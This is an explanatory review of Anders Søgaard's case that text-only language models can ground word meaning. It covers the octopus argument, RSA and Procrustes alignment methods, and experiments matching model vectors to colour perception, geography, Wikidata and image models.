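# Anders Søgaard's experiments on whether language models converge with the structure of the world and the brain

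## What is the grounding argument, and how can an experiment test it?

A language model is a program that learns to predict text, and a text-only model learns from written text without images, sound or action. Grounding is a link between a word and what the word is about, beyond its links to other words. The computational linguists Bender and Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a text-only model cannot acquire such links, however much text it gets. Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, thinks that it probably can. He makes the philosophical case in *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023), and he has co-authored experiments that compare the arrangement of words in text-only models with human colour perception, image models and brain recordings. The language models in those experiments date from 2018 to 2023.

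Much of the dispute rests on the philosopher Diego Marconi's distinction between two sides of knowing a word. Calzavarini and Lieto explain in *La modellizzazione computazionale della competenza inferenziale e della competenza referenziale* that referential competence concerns how words relate to the world, and inferential competence how they relate to each other. Knowing that lemons are sour citrus fruits is inferential competence, while being able to pick the lemon out of a fruit bowl is referential competence. Many critics of the grounding argument claim only inferential competence for text-only models.

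### The octopus and the photographs

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between forms and communicative intents, which are about something outside language. They hold that standing meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across all contexts of use, also connects language to things outside it. They argue that a model trained only on form lacks the signal to learn either kind of meaning.

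In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies accurately. It then cuts the cable and poses as B, which works for small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it, the octopus can only reuse replies that B gave to similarly worded messages ("Cool idea, great job!"). When a bear chases A, who needs to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no useful advice.

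The octopus story tests several abilities at once. Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, and got useless continuations. By 2023, according to Søgaard, existing models gave decent advice on such matters. He also objects that many English speakers could not design a coconut catapult, so failing at that task might show a lack of experience rather than a lack of English. But Bender and Koller make a further claim, that the octopus, shown a set of physical objects, could not pick out the one a word refers to. This claim is about referential semantics, and neither good advice about bears nor fluent conversation refutes it.

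The same paper illustrates this claim with a narrower case, in which a system trains on English text and a very large collection of photographs, with no captions or other connection between the two. The system is then shown a picture and asked how many dogs in it are jumping, or shown a picture with a remark about a cute dog and asked what is cute. Bender and Koller call this test ridiculous and say that this is their point, because nothing in the training data connects the words to the pictures. They exempt systems that train on text paired with photographs, which could conceivably learn some meaning.

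### Søgaard's reply

Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) opposed the octopus argument in *The Singleton Fallacy*, holding that a language model could in principle master language as a human does. But they agreed that the octopus could not recognise a bear or a pair of sticks in the real world.

Søgaard rejects the concession. He conjectures that the statistics of which concepts occur together are stable across languages, and across text and images, because people use language to talk about one fairly stable world. He thinks these statistics are enough to determine what words refer to. If he is right, an experiment can test the photograph case. The text gives one arrangement of items, with "dog" near "wolf" and far from "teapot", and the photographs give another. If the two arrangements have the same shape, a simple map could align them and so link words to images without any labelled pictures. Søgaard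 says the argument "fails completely" if such a match is possible without labels.

Søgaard's claim covers only the standing meaning of words, and sometimes only that of a class of words such as colour terms. He sets aside how words combine, which understanding whole utterances also requires. He argues that understanding does not require awareness, which he does not attribute to language models. He agrees with Bender and Koller that understanding requires grounding. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines the further question of whether shared structure is enough to make a word be *about* something.

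Søgaard also points out a loophole in the octopus story, though his main argument does not depend on it. The octopus lives at the same time as the islanders, so it could notice that "storm" and "winter" come up more often at certain times, which would give it a weak link from words to weather.

Søgaard illustrates the idea with an imaginary radio, tuned to a talk channel, to which an engineer has added a language model and a one-pixel camera. The model records the contexts in which colour words occur. "Violet" and "purple" occur in nearly the same contexts, while "yellow" and "turquoise" occur in somewhat different ones. After years, the model's arrangement of colour words nearly matches the arrangement of colours in human perception. Søgaard counts that as inferential semantics. Referential semantics would require a mapping from colour words to pixel values. He argues that if the words and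 the camera's colours are arranged in the same way, the device can find this mapping without any examples that pair words with colours.

He allows one exception. If the colours lay at equal distances from one another on a sphere, every way of matching words to colours would fit equally well, and the shape could not identify the right one. The problem is slightly broader than he states, since any symmetry in the arrangement leaves at least two matchings tied. The thought experiment also assumes that talk about colours reproduces the layout of colours, which a sceptic will doubt and which has to be measured.

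### Words as vectors

A model represents each word by a word vector, a list of numbers that serve as the coordinates of a point, and a model's word vectors together form its vector space. The method is based on the linguist Zellig Harris's observation in 1954 that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017) explain in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* that one standard technique in effect compresses a large table with a row for each word and a column for each context. The entry for word a and context b is their pointwise mutual information, log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))], which is positive when a and b occur together more often than chance predicts. If "lemon" appears in one passage in a thousand and "yellow" in one in a hundred, they would appear together by chance in one passage in 100,000. If they actually appear together in one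 in 10,000, the ratio is ten and the entry is high. Words with similar rows get vectors that are close together.

Newer models give a word a different vector in every sentence, so experimenters average these vectors to get one per word. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023), Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Søgaard, average a word's vectors from many Wikipedia sentences. They also run many pictures of a thing through an image model and average the resulting vectors.

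A single vector carries no information on its own. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, explain that two training runs on the same data, with the same algorithm, will produce vectors for "cat" that point in different directions, because each run starts from random values. The runs share the position of "cat" relative to everything else. Comparing two spaces therefore means comparing these relations, and Søgaard's field has two main ways of doing it.

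### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers choose a set of items, make a table of the distances between every pair of items in each of two spaces, and then correlate the two tables. A hundred items yield 4,950 distances per table. RSA doesn't require fitting a map from one space to the other, and the spaces can have different numbers of dimensions, so the method is convenient for comparing a language model with a brain scan.

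Nili and colleagues recommend a rank correlation, such as Spearman's, which compares only the order of the distances from smallest to largest, because they do not want to assume that distances in a model are proportional to distances in a brain recording. Two spaces with a perfect score can therefore still have different shapes. RSA also requires the experimenter to know beforehand which item in one space corresponds to which item in the other, since both tables must list the items in the same order. It can detect that two spaces are alike, but it cannot by itself match words to images.

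### Fitting a map

The other approach fits a linear map, a matrix that converts vectors in one space into vectors in the other. The experimenter fits the matrix on some known pairs and tests it on held-out pairs, because an unrestricted matrix in 300 dimensions can fit any 300 independent pairs perfectly, even if the spaces have nothing in common.

Procrustes analysis restricts the matrix to rotations and reflections. If the columns of a matrix A are the image vectors of the known pairs and the columns of B are the matching word vectors, the method finds the matrix R that minimises ||RA − B||, the overall size of the mismatch, subject to RᵀR = I. Under this condition R cannot stretch the space, so it preserves all distances, as Conneau and colleagues note. The exact solution comes from a singular value decomposition, which splits the product BAᵀ into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections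 and Σ holds the stretching. Removing Σ gives R = UVᵀ. When the two spaces differ in dimension, Li and colleagues first compress the larger one.

They score the result by precision at k (P@k), the share of test items whose correct word is among the k nearest words after mapping. In their example, the experimenter fits R on an apple and a banana, then maps the image vector of a lemon. If the nearest word is "lemon", P@1 is 100%. A high score is harder to reach with a larger vocabulary, since a random guess among N words has a 1 in N chance of being correct at P@1. A known problem with the measure is that in spaces with many dimensions, some words become "hubs" that lie near many others and displace correct answers from the nearest words.

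### A worked example

Take three colours in two dimensions, with coordinates invented for the purpose.

| Colour | Text vector | Image vector |
|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| orange | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| blue | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |

The distances between the colors are the same in both spaces. Red and orange are 0.63 apart, orange and blue 1.90, and red and blue 2.00, so RSA gives 1. The spaces look unrelated if we compare their vectors directly, because the two vectors for red are at right angles and the text vector nearest to the image of red is "orange".

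We now fit a map from images to words using only red and orange. BAᵀ has rows (−0.48, 1.64) and (−0.36, 0.48). Its decomposition contains stretches of 1.8 and 0.2, and removing them leaves a clockwise quarter turn, which sends any point (x, y) to (y, −x). The turn moves the image vector for blue, which was not used in the fitting, from (0, −1) to (−1, 0). This is exactly where the text model has "blue", so P@1 is 100%. With one test item and three candidate words, guessing at random would give the same score a third of the time, so real experiments need many test items and large vocabularies.

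The same three points show what the known pairs contribute. If red were the only known pair, a mirror reflection would fit as well as the quarter turn but would put orange in the wrong place. With no known pairs, there are six ways to match the three images to the three words, but only one preserves all the distances, because the three distances differ. If the colours were evenly spaced around a circle, all six matchings would preserve the distances, which is a simple case of Søgaard's exception.

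### With and without known pairs

In Bender and Koller's photograph case, the system has no examples of words paired with photographs. Paired alignment, which fits a map between two spaces using known pairs, can show that the spaces have similar shapes, but the experimenter has supplied some of the links that the system was supposed to lack. Unpaired alignment is the stricter test because it uses only the shapes of the spaces.

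Conneau and colleagues set a precedent for it in translation by aligning word vectors from pairs of languages without a dictionary. They trained a map together with a second network, the discriminator, which was trained to distinguish mapped words from genuine words of the target language, and adjusted the map until the discriminator did badly. They then used frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours as a provisional dictionary and refined the map with Procrustes analysis. On an English–Italian benchmark, the method reached 66.2% accuracy, against 63.7% for the best method that used known translation pairs.

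Bender and Koller anticipated the difficulty. They wrote that if translation systems built from unpaired text became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They can still argue that it doesn't, since a map from English to Italian only links text to text. Søgaard needs the same method to link words to something other than words. His 2023 article includes an image experiment that still relies on a few known pairs, and he infers from the success in translation that matching without any pairs will probably be possible too.

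## Do models trained only on text recover the layout of colours, places and concepts?

Colour makes a good first test because researchers have measured how people see it. CIELAB, a standard colour space, locates each colour by its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours in this space roughly matches how different they look. If talk about colours reproduces their layout, as Søgaard's imaginary radio requires, a text-only model should arrange its colour words similarly.

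### Colour words in three language models

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, including Søgaard, made this comparison for English in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). They started from a survey in which 51 American speakers gave one-word names to 330 colour chips. The speakers used 122 different words, including rare ones such as "puke" and "seafoam", and the researchers kept the 18 most common.

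They took vectors for these words from BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in missing words, and from ELECTRA, which learns to spot words that another network has swapped in. They either gave the model the colour word alone, averaged its vectors over random web sentences, or averaged them over template sentences such as "the skirt is red". They used the same templates for every colour, so only the colour word varied. For comparison, they used tables of co-occurrence counts and fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector.

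For the RSA, each term's position in CIELAB is the average position of the chips people called by that name. The eighteen terms make 153 pairs. The score is Kendall's tau, which depends on how often the two spaces agree about which of two pairs of colours is closer together. Chance would give a tau of 0, and a tau of 0.25 means the spaces agree on about five comparisons in eight.

| Source of vectors | RSA, word alone | RSA, web sentences | RSA, templates | Linear map |
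|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.74–0.76 |
| RoBERTa | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.74–0.77 |
| ELECTRA | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.75–0.78 |
| fastText | 0.23 | – | – | 0.72 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.11–0.17 | – | – | 0.70–0.72 |

The score for each of the three language models comes from its best layer, one of the successive stages of its processing. The choice of layer matters most for RoBERTa, which scores 0.33 on colour words presented alone but averages 0.02 across all layers. Erratic results are unsurprising in that setting, because colour words rarely appear alone in training text. With sentences, scores vary less between layers, and the averages range from 0.14 to 0.20. Shuffling the colours removed the correlation, so the match isn't an accident of the method. But it is weak, and fastText does about as well as the language models.

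The match also seems coarse. In both CIELAB and BERT, "violet" is close to "purple", "lavender" and "pink" and far from "olive" and "aqua". Abdou and colleagues found no consistent agreement on the order of colours within such clusters.

Larger versions of BERT did better. With template sentences, the best RSA score was 0.08 for BERT-mini, 0.16 for BERT-base and 0.24 for the large version. Warm colours fitted better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that people communicate warm colours more efficiently, perhaps because objects that matter to us are more often red or yellow than blue. Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", fitted worse. Those that appear in many different grammatical roles, or often directly modify a noun, fitted better. Plain assertions like "the banana is yellow" gave no advantage, although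 they seem the most informative about colour.

In a preliminary test, two models trained on images or video as well as text did no better than the text-only ones. This could mean that text already supplies what the test measures, or that those early models had learned little about colour from the images or video.

### What the linear map measures

The linear-map scores look far more impressive than the RSA scores. The map predicts a chip's CIELAB coordinates from a vector for the chip, and is fitted on five-sixths of the chips and tested on the rest. The score is the share of variance explained minus the share explained when the chips' colours are shuffled.

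A language model has no vector for a colour chip, so Abdou and colleagues built one by averaging the vectors of the words that people used for it. If 30 speakers called a chip "red" and 21 called it "orange", its vector is 30/51 of the vector for "red" plus 21/51 of the vector for "orange". The input therefore contains human naming data, from which one could already infer a lot about where the chip lies.

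Let P be the table of naming shares, with a row for each chip and a column for each term, and let the rows of E be the term vectors. The chip vectors are PE, and a linear map W turns them into PEW. If the 18 term vectors are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), we can choose W to send each term to any point, such as its average colour in CIELAB. The chip in the example would then land between red and orange, a little closer to red, which is a good guess. It would land there even if E were filled with random numbers, because 18 random vectors in 1,024 dimensions are almost certain to be independent.

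Testing on held-out chips doesn't expose the problem, since the same 18 words name both the training and test chips. The shuffled control doesn't expose it either, because shuffling breaks the link between a chip's names and its colour. Random word vectors would therefore fail the control and pass the real test, just as BERT's do.

The scores fit this explanation. Given colour words alone, BERT averages 0.01 on RSA but 0.73 on the linear map. BERT-mini also reaches 0.73 on the linear map, and its best RSA score is 0.08. The arrangement of the words may still affect the linear-map score, because the fitting method penalises large weights, which makes some arrangements easier to fit than others. This might explain why the language models beat the baselines by a few points. A stricter test would give each term a random vector and measure how far the score falls, or hold out every chip that people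 call "orange".

This objection does not apply to RSA, which uses only the term vectors from the model. The evidence from this experiment is therefore limited to 18 words and modest correlations.

### Newer models and longer colour descriptions

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) tested five text-only models from 2023 and 2024 in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*. The models have 2 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), so they are much larger than BERT but small by 2026 standards. The test items were colour descriptions written by people, from "dark green" to "shark skin". The researchers used centred kernel alignment, which compares two tables of similarities much as RSA does. It is 1 for spaces with the same shape and near 0 for unrelated ones, but its values are not comparable with Kendall's tau.

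In samples of 122 English descriptions, the best layers scored between 0.20 and 0.26 and the final layers between 0.08 and 0.17. The best scores were 0.31 to 0.41 for descriptions containing a basic colour term such as "red", compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for the others. In Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the best layer for descriptions with a basic colour term was the input layer, where the model has looked up a vector for each word but hasn't yet related the words to one another.

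Loyola and colleagues also compared descriptions of the same colours in different languages. At the input layer, the alignment between languages was 0.60 to 0.71, much higher than the alignment with CIELAB. They conclude that the models learn how people describe colour in language, not how they see it. This is a problem for Søgaard, who attributes the agreement between languages to the world they share. But part of the agreement may arise because a single multilingual model can use the same word fragments for related words in several languages.

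The low scores for indirect descriptions are weaker evidence against Søgaard's claim, because it concerns colour words and many people would struggle to place "shark skin" in a colour space. For descriptions with basic terms, the newer models show a partial match, as the older ones did.

A simple classifier trained on Mistral's vectors could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy. This is weaker evidence of a colour layout than it seems, because a classifier whose training data included "dark blue" can sort "light blue" correctly by detecting the word "blue", however the colours are arranged.

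### Matching colours without known pairs

Søgaard's argument requires finding the matches from the shapes alone, which none of these tests does. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) tried this with 93 colours in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They had similarity ratings for pairs of colours from 426 people with typical colour vision, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs from 0 to 7.

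Their method tries to match colours so that those far apart in one set of ratings have partners far apart in the other. Given the two tables of dissimilarities, D and D′, it searches for the weights Γ that minimise the sum of (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl over all i, j, k and l. The weight Γ_ik can be read as the probability that colour i in one table is colour k in the other. The search can get stuck in poor solutions, so they ran it 500 times and kept the result with the smallest mismatch. They used the colours' identities only afterwards, to count the correct matches.

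| Compared with human ratings | Rank correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB (amounts of red, green and blue light) | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Chance | – | 1.1% |

GPT-4's result shows that human colour similarities are irregular enough to identify almost every colour by its relations to the others. So Søgaard's exception, where colours are so evenly spaced that many matchings fit equally well, doesn't seem to apply to colours as people judge them.

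The CIELAB row shows that a high RSA score does not guarantee a successful unpaired match. CIELAB's correlation with human ratings is nearly as high as GPT-4's, yet unpaired matching correctly pairs only four of its 93 colours. The correlations in the 2021 study are much weaker, so they give little reason to expect that BERT's colour words could be matched this way. CIELAB is also an imperfect measure of how people perceive colour, which may account for some of the mismatch between it and language models.

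GPT-4's success doesn't settle whether text alone is enough, because OpenAI may have trained it on images too, as Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-3.5 matched only 11 colours, and its gap with GPT-4 could come from images, model size or the amount of text. The prompts also identified each colour by its hex code, a six-character code for the amounts of red, green and blue light. This code gives the model a physical description of the colour, which is a large part of what the octopus lacks. The experiment compared ratings the models gave when asked, because GPT-4's internal vectors were not available.

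### What speakers leave unsaid

Søgaard's conjecture requires that things occur together in text roughly as they do in the world. Reporting bias, people's tendency not to mention the obvious, is one reason to doubt this. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) point out that "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. They asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, and compared the answers with text and with models.

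In Google Books, a colour word comes directly before 5.6% of mentions of objects that have one typical colour, such as carrots, and before 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour, such as shirts. So text gives less information about an object's colour when that colour is predictable. RoBERTa did best of the text-only models on objects with one typical colour, but it chose that colour for only 43% of them, even with the most favourable prompt for each object. The models' colour distributions correlated better with the text than with people's answers. CLIP, which trains on images with captions, was less affected by how rarely text mentions typical colours.

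This is a different ability from the one Abdou and colleagues tested. A model could be wrong about the colour of bananas and still place "yellow" next to "orange". But the bias is one specific way in which text differs from photographs, where most bananas are yellow, and matching words to images without paired examples has to work despite many such differences.

Speakers also omit what their listeners can see. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, derive a ceiling on how often anyone can recover a speaker's intended meaning from the words alone. For colours, they choose N well-separated reference colours and let J be the one nearest to the colour the speaker means. The probability of a close enough guess is then at most

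1 − [H(J|U) − H₂] / log(N − 1),

where H(J|U) is the uncertainty about J that remains once the utterance U is known, and H₂ is a correction of at most one bit. They applied the bound to 38,975 successful rounds of a game in which a speaker sees three colour chips and describes one of them to a listener who sees the same three. "Darkish red" may be enough to pick out a chip from three but not to say exactly which red it is. At one tolerance the ceiling was 70%, and none of six models exceeded it.

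Three of those models had trained on images, and the ceiling would also apply to a person with perfect eyesight who read the messages without seeing the chips. So the theorem limits what a single message conveys out of context. Søgaard claims only that a text-only model can learn what "red" normally refers to, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

### Cities and countries

The layout of places can be measured without relying on human judgement. Text contains indirect clues to it, such as mentions of the bridge between Copenhagen and Malmö. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) took vectors for 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories from sentences like "She moved to X". They fitted a linear map from the vectors to latitude and longitude on 80% of the places and tested it on the rest. Each place has its own vector, so this map avoids the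 flaw in the colour map.

The predictions were off by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average, which is often close enough to find the right continent but not the right country. The errors were still well below those of a control with shuffled locations. For cities, the linear map cut the control's error by 56% with the large version of BERT, 45% with the base version and 36% with GPT-2. Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a fixed vector, cut it by 50%. With a small neural network in place of the linear map, Word2Vec beat all the newer models.

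Splitting the cities at random makes the task easier because most test cities have others from the same country in the training set. The linear map can place a French city near other French cities based on its country alone, without any information about where France lies relative to Poland. The country test is less affected by this problem, and there the linear map cut the error by 35% to 47%. Liétard and colleagues conclude that these models contain limited geographical knowledge and that their spaces are probably not isomorphic to the geographic map. They take the gains from larger models as a sign that text contains more geography than the smaller models extracted.

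### Concepts in a knowledge graph

The broadest of these comparisons covers ordinary vocabulary. In *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023) compared 21 language models with Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as links between entities, such as the link from Paris to France. They represented Wikidata with three sets of vectors, made by existing algorithms that place linked entities close together. From 20,000 common English words, they used 16,000 to fit a Procrustes map and the other 4,000 to test it.

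The best result came from an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, which put 65% of the test words within the 50 nearest neighbours of the right place (P@50). Chance would give 1.25%. Larger models generally did better within each family, and words with a single meaning did better than ambiguous ones. Size explains much less across families. BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, reached 51%, while Pythia-6.9B, with more than 60 times as many, reached 24%. The choice of graph vectors also matters, as the same OpenAI model scored only 28% with another set. P@50 is a lenient measure, because a word can land among the right 50 neighbours when the map has found only its general topic.

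Christiansen and colleagues say that the results settle the debate over whether language models acquire inferential semantics, but have no bearing on what makes a mental symbol be about something. The second claim limits how much the experiment can support Søgaard's case against Bender and Koller. Wikidata's entry for "lemon" links to other entries, not to any actual lemon, so mapping a language model to Wikidata connects symbols to symbols, as mapping English to Italian does.

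## Do language models and image models arrange concepts alike?

Unlike the match with Wikidata, a match between a language model's vectors and an image model's would link words to something other than words, because image models train on pixels. With Bender and Koller's photograph case in mind, Li and colleagues looked for such a match among thousands of things that people photograph.

### Mapping pictures to words

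Søgaard and his colleagues compared fourteen language models, from the BERT, GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-2 families, with fourteen image models from three families. ResNet models learn to name the object in a photograph. SegFormer models first learn the same task, then learn to divide a scene into labelled regions. MAE models learn without labels to reconstruct a photograph from a few visible patches.

The pictures came from ImageNet-21K, a large collection of photographs in categories, each with one or more names. Li and colleagues kept categories with more than 100 pictures and names that appear at least five times in Wikipedia. They left out every category in ImageNet-1K, the subset the image models had trained on. This left 5,942 categories and 7,194 names.

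The researchers used one averaged vector for each category and each name. For each of five random splits, they fitted a Procrustes map from images to words on 70% of the categories and tested it on the rest. The task was to find each test category's name among 79,059 candidates, most of them from a general English word list.

The best pair was ResNet152 with OPT-30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters. Its P@100 was 64.1%, but only about one category in twenty mapped to exactly the right word. Chance would give a P@100 of 0.15%. A map to only the length and frequency of words scored 0.6%, so those features cannot explain the result. When the researchers shuffled the word vectors, the score fell to 0.1%, which shows that fitting a map on thousands of pairs does not produce a match on new words unless the spaces are alike.

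The table gives the P@100 of the largest model in each family, averaged here from the scores Li and colleagues report for three groups of concepts.

| Language model | MAE | SegFormer | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 37% | 43% | 46% |
| GPT-2 XL | 43% | 48% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 52% | 56% | 63% |
| OPT-30B | 56% | 60% | 64% |

Within each family of language models, larger models matched the image models better. The score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size and showed no sign of levelling off, while larger image models helped much less. Vector length may confound this trend, because small language models have short vectors. The smallest BERT uses 128 numbers per word, so the researchers had to compress the image vectors to 128 dimensions. This compression probably explains little of the trend among the larger models, since 256 dimensions keep about 97% of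 the variation in the largest image models' vectors.

Ambiguous words matched badly. With ResNet152 and OPT-30B, P@100 was 57.2% for names with one meaning and 25.4% for names with four or more, though each group had only about a hundred test words. Averaging probably contributes to this, because a single vector for "crane" mixes sentences about birds with sentences about building sites. Rare names did better than common ones, with 64.0% for names outside the 100,000 most frequent and 24.7% for those in the top 10,000. A shortage of examples would be expected to produce the opposite pattern. Common words may have done worse because they tend to have more meanings.

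ImageNet's categories are mostly nouns, so Li and colleagues also tested a set of 1,690 words that includes verbs and adjectives. A map fitted only on nouns reached a P@100 of 61.2% for verbs and 57.3% for adjectives, again with ResNet152 and OPT-30B. High scores are easier to reach with such a small vocabulary, because 100 guesses cover 6% of it. The map almost never found the exact word, but it carried over to other parts of speech well enough to find the right region.

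In a separate test, 297 known pairs were enough to produce a map that scored well above chance, so the method does not need thousands.

Søgaard's 2023 pilot of this experiment reported a P@100 of 68% for BERT-Large with ResNet152, compared with 46% in the table. The later study excluded the categories ResNet had trained on and averaged over five splits, and the pilot describes neither step. The two studies may also have used different numbers of known pairs to fit the map. Any of these differences could have changed the score, so the drop doesn't show how much of the pilot's score came from categories ResNet had trained on.

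### Is the world the only thing the models share?

Li and colleagues argue that language and image models train on independent data, so the world is their only common source of bias. By this argument, if the two kinds of model arrange concepts alike, it must be because both model the world.

This premise is false for ResNet and SegFormer, which both learned from human labels. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. A ResNet model learns to separate pictures with different labels, so its vectors can pick up part of the structure of English vocabulary. Li and colleagues acknowledge a weak bias of this kind and treat the MAE models as their strongest evidence.

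MAE is a better test than ResNet because it was trained only on pixels, without labels. It reached about 56% with OPT-30B, compared with ResNet's 64%, so most of the match remains without labels in training. The eight-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of labels, because the two models also differ in design.

The MAE test still uses labels to decide which photographs go into each average, so someone has already separated the royal palms from the coconut palms. A system with an unsorted pile of photographs, as in Bender and Koller's case, would have to find these groups itself. The random splits may also make the test easier. If coconut palms are among the known pairs, a map can place royal palms fairly well, because the trees look similar and their names share a word.

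In one example, Li and colleagues use MAE and OPT-30B to list the 100 words nearest to the mapped picture of a royal palm. "Palm" and "royal palm" come near the top, but so do "palais" and "palazzo", with "palatinate" not far behind. The last three have little in common with a palm tree except their spelling. Language models build many words from shared fragments, which may be why words that begin alike are close together. The image model has no access to spelling, so shared spelling cannot create the match by itself. But the presence of these words in the list counts against the researchers' view that a 100-word neighbourhood is a rough class of similar things.

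Photographers and writers also share human interests, which affect what they record. Language models and image models may therefore agree on how people divide up the world rather than on the world itself. This weakens the case for inferring a model of the world from similar vectors, but it matters less for Søgaard's reply to Bender and Koller. His reply only requires that the two arrangements agree, for whatever reason, and that they would still agree if nobody labelled the pictures.

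### Contamination and history

Eichholtz objects in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* that a system aligned in this way does not learn reference, because the alignment method introduces "semantic contamination". The clearest example is the known pairs, which give the system some of the links it was supposed to find. The shuffled baseline limits this objection, because the pairs would not help with new words if the spaces had different shapes. The experiment is still good evidence that the spaces are structurally similar, but it does not show a system working out reference unaided.

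Eichholtz doubts that resemblance can fix reference, and also argues that the vectors lack the right history. On a common view, a representation is about something partly because of its past relations with that thing. A person's name, for example, goes back to an occasion when someone gave it to them. Lemons played no such part in the training of a text-only model, and a higher P@100 would not change that.

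One possible reply is that the text has the right history, because its writers had seen lemons. Li and colleagues mention several philosophers who explain reference in language models through causal links of this kind. But if the writers' history makes the model's word refer to lemons, the word would refer to them whether or not the model's vectors matched an image model's. The alignment experiments would then be irrelevant to whether the word refers.

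### Matching without known pairs

The contamination objection would be much weaker if a system could find the map from the shapes alone. Li and colleagues tried three algorithms, including the one Conneau and colleagues used for translation, but all three failed. When they started the search from a map learned from known pairs, with some noise added, the algorithms could recover from the noise up to a point. They took this as a sign that a search without known pairs would succeed with enough random starts.

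In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) got further by matching small sets of categories. They looked for the one-to-one matching that best preserves the distances between categories, much as the unpaired colour experiment did. Ten categories allow about 3.6 million matchings, few enough for a computer to find the best one. With DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, the best matching was up to 80% correct on one set of ten categories and 100% on another. Chance is 10%.

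Their results for larger sets are weaker evidence. They used the true pairs to select categories on which the two models already agreed, and accuracy still fell as the sets grew. They also used labels to average the pictures, except in one test where an algorithm sorted the pictures into ten groups without labels. In that test, the best combination of models classified 51% of the pictures correctly.

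Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, aligned individual photographs with individual captions, without using categories. Their method, GeoWarP, first divides the photographs and the captions into 30 clusters each, and matches photograph clusters to caption clusters by how similarly their centres are arranged. It repeats this on 30 random samples and combines the results into a rough map. It then alternates between assigning each photograph in a batch to a caption under the current map and fitting a new Procrustes map to those assignments.

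The error is the share of captions that lie closer to a mapped photograph than its own caption does, which is 0 for a perfect map and 0.5 for chance. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, the error averaged 0.154 over 21 pairs of models, so about 154 of 1,000 captions would be closer than the right one. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 0.0006. When the captions came from a different dataset, the average error rose to 0.236. The maps could often place a photograph near captions for the right kind of scene, but its own caption was seldom the closest.

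A month later, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, made the method much more reliable by pooling models. They ran seven image models on the same photographs and three text models on the same captions. Because they knew which vectors within each group belonged to the same item, they could combine the models into one image space and one text space without linking any picture to any text. They then ran the GeoWarP procedure once, between the two pooled spaces, and derived a map for each of the 21 pairs of an image model and a text model. No photograph used in the fitting had its own caption among the texts.

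| Method | Mean error | Failed fits | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoWarP, one pair of models at a time | 0.146 | 68 of 105 | 10.9% |
| Pooled models | 0.010 | 0 of 105 | 19.6% |
| Map fitted on 41,391 true pairs | 0.004 | 0 of 105 | 24.7% |

The 105 fits come from the 21 pairs of models, with five random starts each, and a fit counts as failed if its error exceeds 0.05. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of new pictures whose nearest category name is the correct one, averaged over ten collections. A map fitted without known pairs reaches 19.6%, and one fitted on true pairs reaches only 24.7%, so the lack of known pairs explains only part of the low accuracy. Much of the shortfall comes from the vectors or from the restriction to a simple map.

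This comes close to the match that Søgaard predicted and that Bender and Koller considered absurd. The image models had trained without labels, which removes part of the worry about ResNet. But the texts were captions people wrote while looking at photographs much like those in the image set. Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that much of the text on the web doesn't describe visual scenes and may share less structure with images. Two of the three text models were sentence encoders, which developers train to place texts with similar meanings close together. The third, Qwen3-8B, was an ordinary language model, and the pooled method aligned it too.

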